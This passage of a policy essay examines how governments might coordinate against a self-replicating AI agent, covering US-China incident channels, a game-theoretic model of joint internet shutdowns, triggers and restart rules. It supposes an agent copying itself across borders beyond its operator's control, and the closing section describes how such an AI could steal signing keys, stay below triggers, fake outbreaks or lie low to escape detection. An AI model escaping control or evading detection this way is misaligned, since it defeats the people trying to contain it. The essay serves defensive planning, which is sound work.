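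Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* disagree about what should trigger an alert. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggests an alert when an AI agent gains unauthorized access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's threshold would give earlier warning but produce many more alerts.

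Triolo also points out that both governments would first need to require their own companies to report serious incidents. A hotline between capitals would not have sped up the warning in the Medicare case, because OpenAI caused the delay.

The channel could also fail when relations are worst. China suspended regular talks with the US military on maritime safety in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. The talks resumed only in April 2024, according to UA.News' *US and China agree 2027 maritime working group agenda*. The first AI dialogue took place within the two countries' trade talks, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports, and new American limits on access to chips were already straining relations in November. An emergency line would be safer if technical staff ran it and kept answering during a trade dispute. Kelly,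 Mishra and Murphy (2026) similarly argue in *Before the first AI crisis* for a habit of talking before it is needed.

Other official networks reach more countries but have narrower purposes. The G7's network of cybercrime contacts is available around the clock, mainly to preserve electronic evidence. The United Nations has had a directory of diplomatic and technical contacts for cyber incidents since 2024, and more than 100 countries have joined it. The international network of AI safety institutes works mostly on testing models, and China isn't a member.

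The British think tank Chatham House suggests that the UN's digital technology office could write protocols for cross-border AI incidents, because an organization can use its own procedures without waiting for states to agree on a treaty. This may be more realistic than a treaty, since Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

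### Who disconnects first

Governments may prefer to wait before disconnecting, even if they have good contacts with each other. A country that disconnects first loses trade and services at once, while others can wait to see whether it helps. If one country stays connected, copies of the AI can survive there and return when the rest reconnect. A government whose own hospitals and banks are not under attack has little reason to accept the losses from a shutdown that mostly protects other countries.

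Suppose ten countries each have to decide on a two-week shutdown that would cost them $15.8 billion, West's estimate for the rich country in the cost example. If all ten disconnect, each avoids $25 billion of harm. If even one stays connected, the others avoid only $5 billion. Let q be the probability that the other nine all disconnect. A government gains on average only if

25q + 5(1 − q) > 15.8

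which means that q must exceed 54 percent. If each of the other nine is 90 percent likely to comply, the chance that all of them do is only 39 percent, so the government should stay connected. At 95 percent each, the chance is 63 percent, and it should disconnect. All ten governments could therefore want a joint shutdown and still not carry it out, because each has slightly too little confidence in the others.

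A government does not need to trust other countries to join a shutdown if acting alone saves more than it costs. By Deloitte's estimate, the shutdown would cost $2 billion, less than the $5 billion it would save even if others refused. Suspending accounts or filtering particular networks would cost even less, so the same reasoning favors trying those measures before a national cut. Countries could also stay connected to each other and block only the one that refuses, which would give it a reason to cooperate, but they would have to find every route to it through third countries.

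A mass disconnection may also look like preparation for war. Monitoring services abroad would see a country's routes or traffic disappear within minutes, but could not tell why. Iran disconnected on the day of the February airstrikes, and a government might reasonably suspect that a rival going offline was protecting itself before an attack or hiding troop movements. The suspicion would be greatest if the two governments were already blaming each other for the AI's attacks, as in the first turn of RAND's game. A warning sent beforehand could help if it travels over a line that doesn't depend on the networks being shut down.

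### Agreeing on triggers and restarts beforehand

An advance agreement could raise each government's confidence in the others. It could name the people to call, the keys used to authenticate orders, and the evidence that would start a joint response. For example, a response could start when two independent technical teams confirm that an agent is copying itself across borders and that its operator cannot stop it. The measured doubling time of the copies could then determine how long governments may deliberate. Regular drills would show whether the phone numbers still work. ICANN learned to check its registry contacts after some proved wrong during the Conficker response.

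Governments should agree on how to reconnect before they disconnect. Egypt restored most of its routes in under half an hour, so the technical work can be quick, but deciding to reconnect may take longer. Each government could insist that the others prove their networks are clean first, and then nobody would reconnect. Even a single organization, Ireland's health service, needed ten days just to publish its rules for reconnecting computers.

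A safer restart would begin with a few monitored links for software updates, payments and medical services. Governments could add more links after several doubling times without new infections. If the number of copies doubled daily and the cleanup missed one, there would be about a thousand after ten days, which would be much easier to notice. An agent that stayed quiet during those days could still escape detection.

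Such plans create their own risks. A government could declare an AI emergency to silence protesters, and foreign companies that had promised to obey quickly would be helping it. An AI that stole the contact list and signing keys could order the defenders to go offline. Even without the keys, an AI that knew the triggers could stay just below them, or fake an outbreak to make countries disconnect themselves.

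These objections are strongest against automatic national shutdowns, where a false alarm or a stolen key could do the most damage. They are much weaker against contact lists, drills and agreed restart rules, which give nobody the power to disconnect anyone. For targeted cuts, an agreement could require confirmation from two countries and make every order expire within a day or two unless both renew it. Each government would still decide whether to shut down its own national network. Some would probably decide too late, but a compromised system could not disconnect all of them at once.
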